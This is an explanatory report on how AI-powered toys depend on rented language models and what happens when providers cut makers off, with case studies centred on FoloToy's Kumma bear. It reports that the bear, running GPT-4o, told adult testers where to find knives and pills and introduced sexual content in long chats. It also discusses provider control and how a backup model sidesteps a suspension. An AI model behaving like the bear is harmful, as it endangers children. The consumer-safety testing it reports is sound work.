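# What owners of a device lose when its AI model provider cuts off the maker

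## How a talking device depends on a model its maker rents

Talking toys, companion robots and wearable assistants hold open-ended conversations using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that composes replies. The model usually runs in a data centre rather than on the device, and it often belongs to a different company from the one that sold the device. The seller pays that company for access, and if the arrangement ends, the device can lose the function its owner bought it for.

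Toys could talk before such models existed. Mattel's Hello Barbie combined speech recognition with task-specific AI. Newer toys such as Curio, Chatty Bear and Bondu run on models similar to those behind chatbots for adults. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) links this change to more flexible conversation and to the usual chatbot faults of wrong answers, unsuitable content and unpredictable behaviour.

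The *provider* runs a language model and sells access to it, as OpenAI and Google do. The *maker* builds and sells a device that uses the provider's model. The *owner* is the person who bought the device, or the household that uses it. The maker's software reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies. Each request includes an *API key*, a string of characters that identifies the paying account and that the provider can disable. In a *cutoff*, the provider withdraws the maker's access to its models, temporarily or permanently.

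A *companion device* is a toy, robot or wearable sold as something to talk to and form a bond with. If it runs on a rented model, it is *cloud-dependent*, meaning its main functions run on remote servers and stop when those servers do. Owners call a device *bricked* when its hardware is intact but it no longer does anything useful.

### Who has a contract with whom

OpenAI suspended the toy company FoloToy in November 2025 over its Kumma teddy bear. FoloToy's toys make a good example because the company publishes its terms and much of its server documentation.

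OpenAI's contract is with the maker. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI calls the business that signs up the "Customer", the product it builds a "Customer Application" and anyone who uses that product an "End User". The Customer is responsible for what End Users do through its product. If OpenAI warns of a suspension, it warns the Customer. In a clause on third-party beneficiaries, OpenAI and the maker state that they intend nothing in the agreement to give anyone else a right to sue. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers businesses and developers but generally not consumers, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

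The owner's contract is with the maker, or with the shop that sold the toy. FoloToy's terms of service (2025) are an agreement under Singapore law between FOLOTOY CREATIVE PTE. LTD. and "you", meaning the user or supervising parent. No model provider is a party to it. FoloToy bars anyone under 18 from registering, so the child who talks to the toy has no agreement with FoloToy or the model provider.

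The terms don't specify a model. In a privacy policy with the same effective date, FoloToy (2025) tells owners that its model providers "may include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, and future vendors", which already covers a change of provider. US Senator Blackburn's office later asked FoloToy to name, by 25 February 2026, the specific companies that receive data from its products.

### From the button to the answer

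FoloToy's *Using Your Own API* describes all the company's products as clients of a server. When a child holds down a toy's talk button and asks why the sky is blue, the toy streams the recording to the server over the home Wi-Fi. The server sends the audio to a speech-to-text service, then sends the transcript to a language model. The model streams back its reply, which the server passes sentence by sentence to a text-to-speech service. The toy plays the resulting MP3 audio in order.

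According to FoloToy's *Getting Started*, 512 megabytes of memory is enough to install the server, since the heavy computing usually happens elsewhere. Four companies can therefore take part in one answer. A FoloToy server could use Alibaba to transcribe the question, the Chinese provider Moonshot to compose the reply and ElevenLabs to voice it. One company, such as OpenAI, could also supply all three services, in which case the whole conversation may depend on a single account.

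Most of the toy's character comes from a text file on the server. FoloToy's *Role Configuration* sets out the file in full. It defines seven characters, each with a greeting and a set of instructions for the model. One character, Companion Bunny, is told to be friendly and lively, praise the child often, use language a five-year-old understands and ask for her opinion each time. Even the greeting comes from the server, which converts it into speech and sends it to the toy.

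The maker's safeguards are on the server too. FoloToy's software puts a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, at the start of its requests to the language model, according to FoloToy's *Change system prompt*. The prompt influences what the model writes but doesn't check the result, and the sample prompt for Companion Bunny lists no subjects to avoid. A stricter design would add a separate filter that inspects each reply before the toy plays it. FoloToy's published settings include no such filter, though the service the company hosts for ordinary buyers may have one. Any filter would have to work quickly, because the server starts turning a reply into speech before the model has finished writing it.

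A maker can also rent a filter, which the provider can withdraw. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down its text-moderation models in October 2025 and directed customers to a successor. The provider also trains the model to decline some requests, which is a further safeguard. The maker can't transfer that training to another model, so if it changes models, it gets whatever training the new one has had.

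### What happens when a key stops working

FoloToy's server has separate settings for each of the three services. The table gives the defaults from FoloToy's *Environment Variables* for the version of the server that customers can install themselves. The company's hosted service may use other models.

| Step | Default service | What the server is left with if this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | OpenAI's whisper-1 | A recording, but no words to send to the language model |
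| Language model | OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The child's question in writing, but no reply |
| Text to speech | edge-tts, a free service with no key to fill in | A written reply that the toy cannot play |

With these defaults, losing access to OpenAI would break two of the three steps but leave the voice working. Because the greeting needs only the voice, a toy set up this way should still be able to introduce itself when a child switches it on, but then fail to answer the first question.

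The maker's engineers can narrow down the cause from the server's logs. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists 401 for a revoked or deactivated key, 429 for an exhausted credit balance, and 403 for a request from an unsupported country. A mistyped key also produces a 401, so engineers can't tell from that code alone why the credentials failed.

The owner sees only a coloured light. FoloToy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that if a blinking green light returns to solid white without an answer, the server has timed out, and if the light blinks yellow, the toy cannot reach the server. A cutoff leaves the maker's server running, so a toy would probably show the green pattern. But the manual for FoloToy's Fofo toy explains flashing green as "Large Model is Thinking" and has no entry for a timeout, so an owner relying on it would not know why the toy failed to answer.

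### Silence, offline functions or a different model

A device's *fallback* is what it does when its usual model is unavailable. If the maker has prepared no fallback and arranges no replacement model, the device stops talking and is bricked, even though its lights, buttons and Wi-Fi still work.

Some devices would keep the functions that need no server. A robot with songs or games in its own memory, for example, could still play them. FoloToy's toys seem to keep very little. The status messages that FoloToy lists for one toy include a request to be charged, a request for help with the network and the sentence "Can't connect to the server, check the configuration and network," none of which is much use to a child. The last message must be stored in the toy, since it plays when the toy can't reach a server.

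The device may also keep working with another model. FoloToy's server keeps the language model's address in a settings file. To switch models, an engineer enters a new address, key and model name and restarts the software with one command. The software works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and with several that use their own formats. Switching to Coze, for example, requires an address, an access token and a bot identifier, as FoloToy's *Coze* shows. *Getting Started* lists nineteen options for the language model alone. One of them, ollama, runs *open-weight models*, whose files anyone can download and run, so no provider can withdraw them. A *displacement* occurs when a cut-off maker moves its devices to another provider or model.

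The owner may not notice when the maker switches models. Nothing in the toy changes, because it only ever connected to the maker's server. The new model receives the same character instructions, and if a separate company provides the voice, the toy sounds the same too. The owner can detect the change only from what the toy says and what it will or won't discuss with a child. Neither FoloToy's terms nor its privacy policy commits the company to announcing a switch.

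The effect of a cutoff depends on how the maker built the product. If FoloToy had written one provider's address and key into the toys, it would have to update every unit in every home. A maker that used a single model to take in speech and return speech would lose all three steps together, along with the familiar voice. Even FoloToy's published settings list only one language model for each character, with no automatic switch to another, so the toy stays silent until somebody changes the model, which can take days.

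An owner with some technical skill can also *self-host*, which means running the server software on a computer at home. FoloToy offers its server for this purpose. The owner then has to arrange the speech and language services, usually by opening an account with a provider. An owner who does this has a contract with the provider, which other owners do not, and the toy would keep working if the provider cut off FoloToy's account.

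### Other causes that look the same

When a toy stops answering, its owner has little idea who made the decision, or whether anyone did. The model provider may have cut off the maker or retired one model, the maker may have gone bankrupt, or a government may have issued an order. Who can fix the problem depends on the cause.

When a maker goes bankrupt, its devices can stop working even if the provider has not withdrawn its model. The maker stops running its own server, and everything that passes through the server stops too, as owners of the children's robot Moxie learned when its maker ran out of money. On a FoloToy toy, the light would blink yellow instead of green. More importantly, there may be no engineer left to enter a new address. Bankruptcies are therefore good evidence of what a device can do without its server, but poor evidence of how long it stays silent after a provider cutoff,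 when the maker is still in business and has every reason to find another model. A bankruptcy can also lead to a cutoff, since OpenAI's agreement lets either side terminate if the other becomes insolvent.

When a provider retires a model, every customer using it loses access, including those that followed the rules. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo, the default language model in FoloToy's file, to shut down on 23 October 2026. As of November 2026, its schedule also listed shutdown dates for two speech models, 6 January 2027 for tts-1 and 26 February for whisper-1. A maker that kept using all three would lose them within about four months. But its account would stay open, and OpenAI announces the dates and recommends replacements. If a toy goes silent because a model was retired, the cause is more likely the maker's neglect than a sanction.

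Replacing a voice is harder to hide than replacing a language model. OpenAI's suggested successor to tts-1 belongs to its Realtime family, which uses a different interface, so the maker probably couldn't switch just by changing the model name in its settings. The toy may also have a noticeably different voice afterwards. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in November 2026, includes a request to keep tts-1 because "familiar voices matter".

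A government order can affect the toy through either the model provider or the maker. OpenAI's agreement lets it suspend a customer when the law requires it, and lists this separately from a breach of its rules. In that case, the maker may have done nothing wrong, and correcting its product would not restore access, though a provider not covered by the order might still accept the maker as a customer. If the order is against the maker's own service, switching providers would not help. FoloToy's terms exclude liability for delays caused by government actions, war, disasters and internet outages.

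## How providers cut customers off, for what reasons and with how much notice

A provider can cut off a maker because the model never leaves the provider's computers. Safety researchers count this as an advantage. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that AI developers allow "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of handing out copies. It argued that developers can more easily restrict what people do with a system, and stop them from modifying it to get round the restrictions, when it runs in the cloud than when it runs on users' own hardware.

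Hosting also lets a developer correct, restrict or switch off a model for everybody after release, for example if testers find that it gives young children dangerous advice. If the developer had published the model's files instead, it could issue a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep running it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, turned this into a procedure based on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and follow up. The paper addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable models, rather than problems with products such as teddy bears. It advises developers to keep control over access to those models, and it leaves out open-weight models because nobody can enforce restrictions on them.

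A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists measures a developer can take: restrict particular users, limit how often they send requests, block a feature or a type of use, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these if it has set thresholds for acting and logs activity continuously.

The measures would affect a talking toy in very different ways. With a limit on requests, the toy might work on most days but fail on Christmas morning, when many children are using theirs at once. A restriction on use could block a company's toys for under-fives but leave its museum guide running. Suspending the maker's account counts as restricting one user, because the provider's user is the company. But a maker's toys normally share its account, so all of them would lose the model, including those that had never said anything objectionable. Shutting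 down the model would cut off the devices of every maker that relied on it.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss drawbacks that include harm to the AI company and coordination problems. For downstream users, who reach a model through someone else's product or build their own products on it, they recommend establishing in advance that the developer may take such measures. A maker can agree to this when it signs up, but the device's owner may not learn of it until the device stops responding.

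There is a good safety argument for letting providers cut makers off. A provider can act at once and without the maker's consent, whereas a product recall depends on owners hearing about it and responding. But a provider can disable a maker's API key just as easily for other reasons, and providers' contracts permit many.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI can suspend or close a business account at any time, without advance notice if it decides this is necessary, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Termination and Service Suspension*. The tracker also says the reasons can go beyond clear breaches of policy.

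Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, are more specific. Anthropic may suspend a customer for breaking its rules on compliance, policies or use. It may also do so if the law prohibits it from supplying the customer, if supplying the customer would materially increase its costs, or if one of its own vendors has withdrawn something the customer's access depends on. For example, if a cloud company cut off Anthropic, Anthropic could suspend a toy maker that had broken no rules.

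A maker can't count on much warning. ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights* reports that Anthropic's terms let it close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, or shut off access immediately in several circumstances, including when it believes the customer has violated the terms. Because a belief is enough, the maker may have to argue its case after its devices have stopped working. Even 30 days is short for a physical product, since a toy bought at Christmas should still work after January.

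A provider can also remove a function without closing the account. OpenAI promises to email the customer if an update materially reduces what its services can do. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice that it is ending the agreement. The maker gets no right to keep the function its toys were built around.

The exit right doesn't cover changes to beta features, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) don't promise that a beta service will be available or uninterrupted. This risk is greater for makers of talking devices than for most customers, because new voice features often start in beta. OpenAI's Realtime API, which takes speech as input and returns speech, was in beta for most of its first year.

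In its service terms, OpenAI warns people who use custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other users have set up, that it or the creator can remove a GPT at any time without notice. OpenAI gives no such warning to the owners of toys that use its models.

Customers have little recourse after a provider cuts them off. Anthropic's usage policy specifies no notice period, appeal process or refund, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination for Policy Violations*, and it also applies to other companies' apps built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Under the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses or "any other consequences" that a suspension causes the customer, so a maker that refunded every owner would have no contractual basis for recovering the money from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from buying,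 selling or transferring API keys, so the maker also could not borrow another company's access to OpenAI.

### Rules on products for children

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, require developers to be at least 18 and bar them from using the API in products directed towards under-18s or likely to be accessed by them. A maker that connects a teddy bear to the API breaks this rule regardless of what the bear says. The rule could also cover a household robot advertised to adults if children are likely to talk to it.

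OpenAI and Anthropic have less restrictive rules on products for children. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18, and OpenAI cited that rule when it suspended FoloToy over Kumma. In 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to let organisations build products for minors on its API if they add certain safety features and tell users that the product uses AI.

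If a toy breaks a rule about behaviour, the maker can fix the toy and ask for its access back. A better filter wouldn't fix a breach of Google's rule, because that rule is about who the toy is for. A toy that depends on the Gemini API could work well for months, then lose its model because somebody at Google noticed who it was for. FoloToy lists Google among its possible providers but doesn't specify which Google service it might use.

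### Dean.Bot and the voice-controlled rifle

Providers had cut customers off before any talking toy made the news. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman then challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee founded by two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to support Phillips had commissioned the chatbot, Dean.Bot, ahead of the New Hampshire primary. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The ban on campaigning applied even though Dean.Bot told visitors that it was an AI tool.

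On a Thursday, The Washington Post asked the committee about OpenAI's rules. In this early case, the committee first tried to keep the bot by asking Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account the next day, four days before the primary, and Delphi took the bot down.

A year later, videos spread online of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken commands. Its builder, an engineer who posts as STS 3D, had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API. OpenAI's policies barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or to automate systems that could affect personal safety. The company told the website Futurism that it had identified the breach itself and instructed the developer to stop before Futurism contacted it.

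Both decisions are easy to defend, partly because users lost little. Dean.Bot was free and would have been of little use after the campaign. The rifle's only owner was the man who built it. Neither case shows what a provider should do when thousands of people have already paid for the product.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Cutoffs between competitors affected far more people. Windsurf and Cursor are code editors in which software developers write code with help from AI models. Their makers, like toy makers, built them on models rented from other companies.

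In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, after news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that week that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

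Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. While its access was restricted, Windsurf sought capacity from other companies that host Claude and let users connect with their own API keys. The sale to OpenAI never went through, and Cognition, another AI coding company, bought Windsurf in July. Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Windsurf regained access without correcting anything in its product, because its prospective owner had changed.

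OpenAI gave Cursor much longer, about 11 weeks. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI announced this late on a Friday, which may be why some accounts give the date as 29 August.

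OpenAI was cutting off Cursor because it distrusted the new owner, SpaceX. It made no complaint about Cursor's own conduct and praised its team. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. It concluded that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow the rules.

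OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum its contract allowed. Cursor had a custom agreement that gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. The proposed cutoff date falls exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the clause may well have set a 90-day limit, though OpenAI didn't publish the clause. OpenAI also said it would not supply Cursor with its next model, Astra, at all.

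Michael Truell of Cursor replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (Gear Live, 2026). IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as strengthening Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, and turning access to models into a competitive tool. This reading is compatible with OpenAI's stated reason, since a company can have good grounds for distrusting a customer and still benefit from losing it. Outsiders can't reliably tell which consideration weighed more.

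Most of Cursor's users had alternatives to OpenAI's models. Cursor said about 5% of its user traffic went to OpenAI's models, and it already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceXAI in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, took this as a sign that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed. A toy whose server lists only one language model sends all of its language-model traffic to that model.

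Cursor users who wanted to stay with OpenAI's models could keep only some functions. OpenAI told them they could enter their own API key, install Codex as an extension inside Cursor, or connect through a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure. A personal key, which OpenAI bills separately, works for chat and for agents on the user's own computer. It doesn't work for autocomplete, automations or cloud agents, because those features use models that Cursor supplies or routes. A toy maker that wanted to offer owners the same option would have to build its server to accept their keys.

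It is less clear whether access ended on 12 November. In its guidance, OpenAI treated the date as a proposal that the two companies still had to confirm, and noted that Cursor could stop earlier. Cursor's undated help page, *Available models*, lists OpenAI among its outside suppliers. The page also mentions Grok 4.7, so it is more recent than the July release of Grok 4.5, but it could have been written before or after the deadline. The case is therefore good evidence of how much notice a large customer can get, but weaker evidence of what happens when the notice period ends.

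### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force their withdrawal, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The withdrawal was unrelated to any one customer's conduct. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

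Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few devices in people's homes can have relied on it. The same order against an older model would have been much worse for owners. Anthropic could not have restored a maker's access, so the maker would have had to change models or wait without knowing how long. Anthropic's exclusion of liability also covers suspensions for legal reasons.

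### What makers can prepare for

The five cases compare as follows.

| Case | Provider's reason | Notice | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot, January 2024 | Political campaigning and impersonation | None reported | Voters lost a free chatbot |
| Voice-controlled rifle, January 2025 | Use in a weapon | An instruction to stop | None beyond the builder |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Expected purchase by a rival | Less than five days | Most direct access to Claude ended, then returned after a different sale |
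| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government order | None reported | Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Purchase by a company OpenAI distrusted | 76 days | No new OpenAI models; existing ones due to end on 12 November |

The table includes only cases that became public. Providers presumably close many small accounts that no one writes about, so the table can't show how often each reason applies or how much notice is typical.

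It is sensible for notice to vary with the risk to users. If a toy is giving children dangerous advice, the provider should act immediately, because the advice would continue during any notice period. When a rival buys a customer that has followed the rules, a few months' delay endangers nobody. Cursor's 76 days fit this reasoning, but Windsurf's users had less than a week, though nobody suggested that anyone was at risk. Cursor had negotiated a notice period into a custom contract, but a small toy company on standard terms probably has nothing similar.

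The EU has rules to help customers switch between cloud services, but as Constantin points out, they don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off.

A careful maker can therefore reduce only part of its risk. Testing the toy thoroughly and following the provider's rules makes a safety suspension less likely, but it does not prevent a government order and may not help if the maker is sold to a company the provider dislikes. Competition could also become a reason to cut off toy makers, as OpenAI has announced a partnership with Mattel and is developing its own devices. Nothing suggests that rivalry played any part in FoloToy's suspension, but the next toy maker that OpenAI suspends will be able to question whether rivalry was a motive. OpenAI could answer more easily if it published its evidence for the suspension and let the maker appeal.

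Makers can keep a second provider's model tested and ready, which protects owners when a model disappears through no fault of the maker. But after a safety suspension, the same backup lets a maker switch models that afternoon without having fixed the toy. Each cutoff over ownership or rivalry gives honest makers another reason to keep a backup, and so makes the next safety cutoff easier to evade.

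## The Kumma teddy bear: one safety suspension followed through

Families had already bought FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear for their children when OpenAI suspended the company in November 2025. A consumer group and several journalists kept checking the bear over the following year, so there is good evidence about whether it became safer, though far less about what its owners experienced.

### What the researchers heard

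The consumer group was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which publishes an annual report on dangerous toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside for the 40th edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, released on 13 November 2025. One of them, the $97 Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to work, so they could fully test only the other three.

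The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that keep a child talking, privacy and parental controls. They held short conversations and others that lasted ten minutes to an hour. The long ones mattered because a chatbot's safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI had acknowledged about its own models that August.

| Toy | Price and stated age | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Adult topics in longer conversations |
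|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model | $99, ages 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small wheeled robot | $199, ages 5 to 10 | Plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little to hold a long conversation |
| FoloToy's Kumma | $99, no stated age | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Became sexually explicit |

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model in a web interface. All four objects in the table come from tests using that default. When the bear said where to find an object, it often recommended asking an adult in the same answer. For example, when a researcher asked about knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a countertop block, then advised getting an adult's help.

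In one of the long conversations, a researcher moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to dating and then mentioned "kink". The bear described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it explained sexual positions and suggested roleplay scenarios that the researchers had not brought up. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. They were more worried that the bear would respond to a single inappropriate word by introducing explicit material.

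The researchers also switched Kumma to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The bear then explained step by step how to light a match and warned never to play with matches alone.

News coverage sometimes mixed up the two models. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* attributed the answers about knives and pills to Mistral, although the researchers had got them from GPT-4o. The distinction matters because OpenAI could withdraw only its own model. If an owner had chosen Mistral, OpenAI's suspension would not have stopped the bear from explaining how to light a match. The published accounts mention no action by Mistral.

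Adult researchers tested the bear, so the tests show only what it could say to a child. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, classifies the case as direct harm to children, but PIRG's report doesn't describe any child who had such a conversation with Kumma.

### The suspension and the week-long audit

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI what it thought of companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI referred the group to its usage policies, which require customers to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations.

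On Friday 14 November, the day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that the company's rules apply to every developer using the API and that it monitors and enforces them (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). Raila did not say in that statement whether the monitoring had detected FoloToy before PIRG did. The researchers' conversations with GPT-4o, some lasting up to an hour, had presumably all passed through OpenAI's servers. The timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of the report.

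OpenAI also didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, as Ars Technica noted in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the suspension had an end date or what FoloToy would have had to do to regain access.

FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its products and told PIRG it was carrying out a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". On Monday 24 November it announced it had begun to restore sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". It said it had strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that a week seemed short but that the real question was whether the toys now performed better.

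In December FoloToy published its own account, *Building AI Toys for Families*. It attributes the pause to concerns about Kumma's answers and emphasises that no regulator had required it: "It was a choice." A parent who relied on this account would not learn that OpenAI, whose model the bear used by default, had suspended FoloToy for breaking child-safety rules.

The Kumma bear was back on sale only ten days after OpenAI confirmed the suspension.

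### Which model the bear used afterwards

Reports differ on which AI Kumma used after its return. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story, says the bear was available for $99 and, according to FoloToy's website, now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the same website calling the toys "powered by GPT-4o" and infers that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But GPT-4o was the default before the suspension, so FoloToy may not have updated the wording.

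The third account, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* by Landymore, reports that the options in the portal where customers choose a model for their bear included GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released that month. The headline is more definite than the article, because neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had reinstated FoloToy, and Landymore could not establish which model the bear used by default. But by December, Landymore was stating as fact, in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, that Kumma had returned with OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

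The reports from AFP and Futurism, Landymore's publication, may both be accurate. Since owners can choose a model, Coze could have been the default while the portal offered alternatives. Coze is a platform for building chatbots rather than a model, so its name doesn't show which model was answering. In December, FoloToy said only that the toys do not rely on any single model provider by default, which doesn't settle the matter either.

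In March 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 and asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked, according to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI's reply is better evidence of whether FoloToy has access than a menu in a customer portal, because OpenAI knows which accounts it has closed, though it may not know whether the same customer has opened another.

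PIRG suggested that FoloToy might be falsely claiming to use GPT-5.1. Alternatively, FoloToy might have opened an account under a different name, which PIRG considered plausible because its own researchers had signed up as developers with very little vetting. It might also have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so the label would have been wrong. Or it might have gained access through a reseller. FoloToy's privacy policy names Microsoft among its possible providers, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, and none that OpenAI restored FoloToy's access.

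FoloToy could clear up much of this by publishing an answer to Senator Blackburn's office, which asked it to name the companies that receive data from its toys.

If OpenAI's reply was accurate, the suspension had lasted four months, continuing well after FoloToy's audit. Either FoloToy had not asked for its access back or OpenAI had not agreed to restore it. Other toy makers can't tell which, so they can't learn from the case how to regain access after fixing a product.

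### Why Kumma improved

PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025 and called it "better behaved". The bear no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about kink, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

The improvement lasted. When PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG also found it less clear which model the bear was using than it had been the year before, according to Pendley's *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (2026).

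The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Within two weeks, FoloToy had faced worldwide bad publicity, lost its main provider, announced new filters and probably changed the bear's default model.

Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. This was a reasonable guess in November, because OpenAI had promoted the GPT-5 family as safer. OpenAI's reply in March makes it much less likely, although a different replacement could have had a similar effect. FoloToy could test whether the model or the filters made the difference by putting PIRG's questions to the old model with the new filters and to the new model without them. Neither FoloToy nor PIRG appears to have published such a comparison.

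The case for the filters is stronger. FoloToy had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, so it had filters of its own to repair. After the audit, it said that the new protections applied across the whole system and that users could not change them. If so, they would also cover Mistral and any other model in the portal that OpenAI's suspension could not affect.

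The 2026 result in longer chats fits this explanation. In 2025, Kumma was at its worst in long conversations, where a model's own training is least reliable. A separate filter can check each reply on its own, however long the child has been talking. This is only indirect evidence, because a more reliable model could produce the same result.

Curio's rocket also suggests that the maker's safeguards matter a lot. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and Murray and colleagues thought the toy relied at least partly on OpenAI's technology. Yet the rocket refused to answer most of the questions that Kumma answered.

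The bad publicity and the suspension began a day apart, and either could have prompted FoloToy's audit. The new filters don't show which one did. Another company's toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, offers a rough comparison. It cost $84.99, was meant for children aged three and up, and was advertised as using a smaller version of GPT-4o. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the rabbit also discussed sexual topics in detail, though it took about twenty minutes to reach them, compared with ten for Kumma. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", much as FoloToy had promised.

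A year later the rabbit failed again, giving PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers and telling them where to find bleach, knives and batteries. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG concluded, as quoted by Daily Voice. The coverage of Alilo's toy mentions no suspension by OpenAI.

FoloToy's toy improved after bad publicity and a suspension. Another maker also received bad publicity but apparently wasn't suspended, and its toy didn't improve. This is some evidence that OpenAI's decision helped, but two companies are far too few to be confident. FoloToy may also have had more to lose, because it was the first to be caught and stopped selling its whole range.

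Most likely, FoloToy's own filters accounted for much of the safety improvement, and the suspension added to the pressure to build them. Losing GPT-4o probably also forced a change of model, which may have helped or made no difference. The case shows that a product can become safer after its maker is cut off, even if the maker finds another model within days.

### The bears already in homes

No public record, at least in English, appears to show what happened to the Kumma bears that families already owned. No owner seems to have reported that a bear stopped talking in November 2025. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy mentioned an interruption in its published statements, and FoloToy's announcements about the pause and the audit included no message to existing owners or offer of a refund. FoloToy may have written to customers privately, and owners may have complained in Chinese or to the press in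 Singapore, where the company is based.

Some headlines, including the one on AFP's story, called the episode a recall, but FoloToy described only a suspension of sales. A suspension protects people who have not bought the bear yet. In a recall, the company would normally also have told owners about the danger and what to do with the bear.

Judging by how FoloToy's server works, any bear on the default setting would have lost its language model when OpenAI disabled FoloToy's access, unless FoloToy had already switched to another. Switching is quick, so the silence could have lasted minutes, or days if FoloToy preferred to finish its audit first. The new bears presumably worked when sales resumed on 24 November, so ten days is a reasonable upper estimate for how long the older ones were silent.

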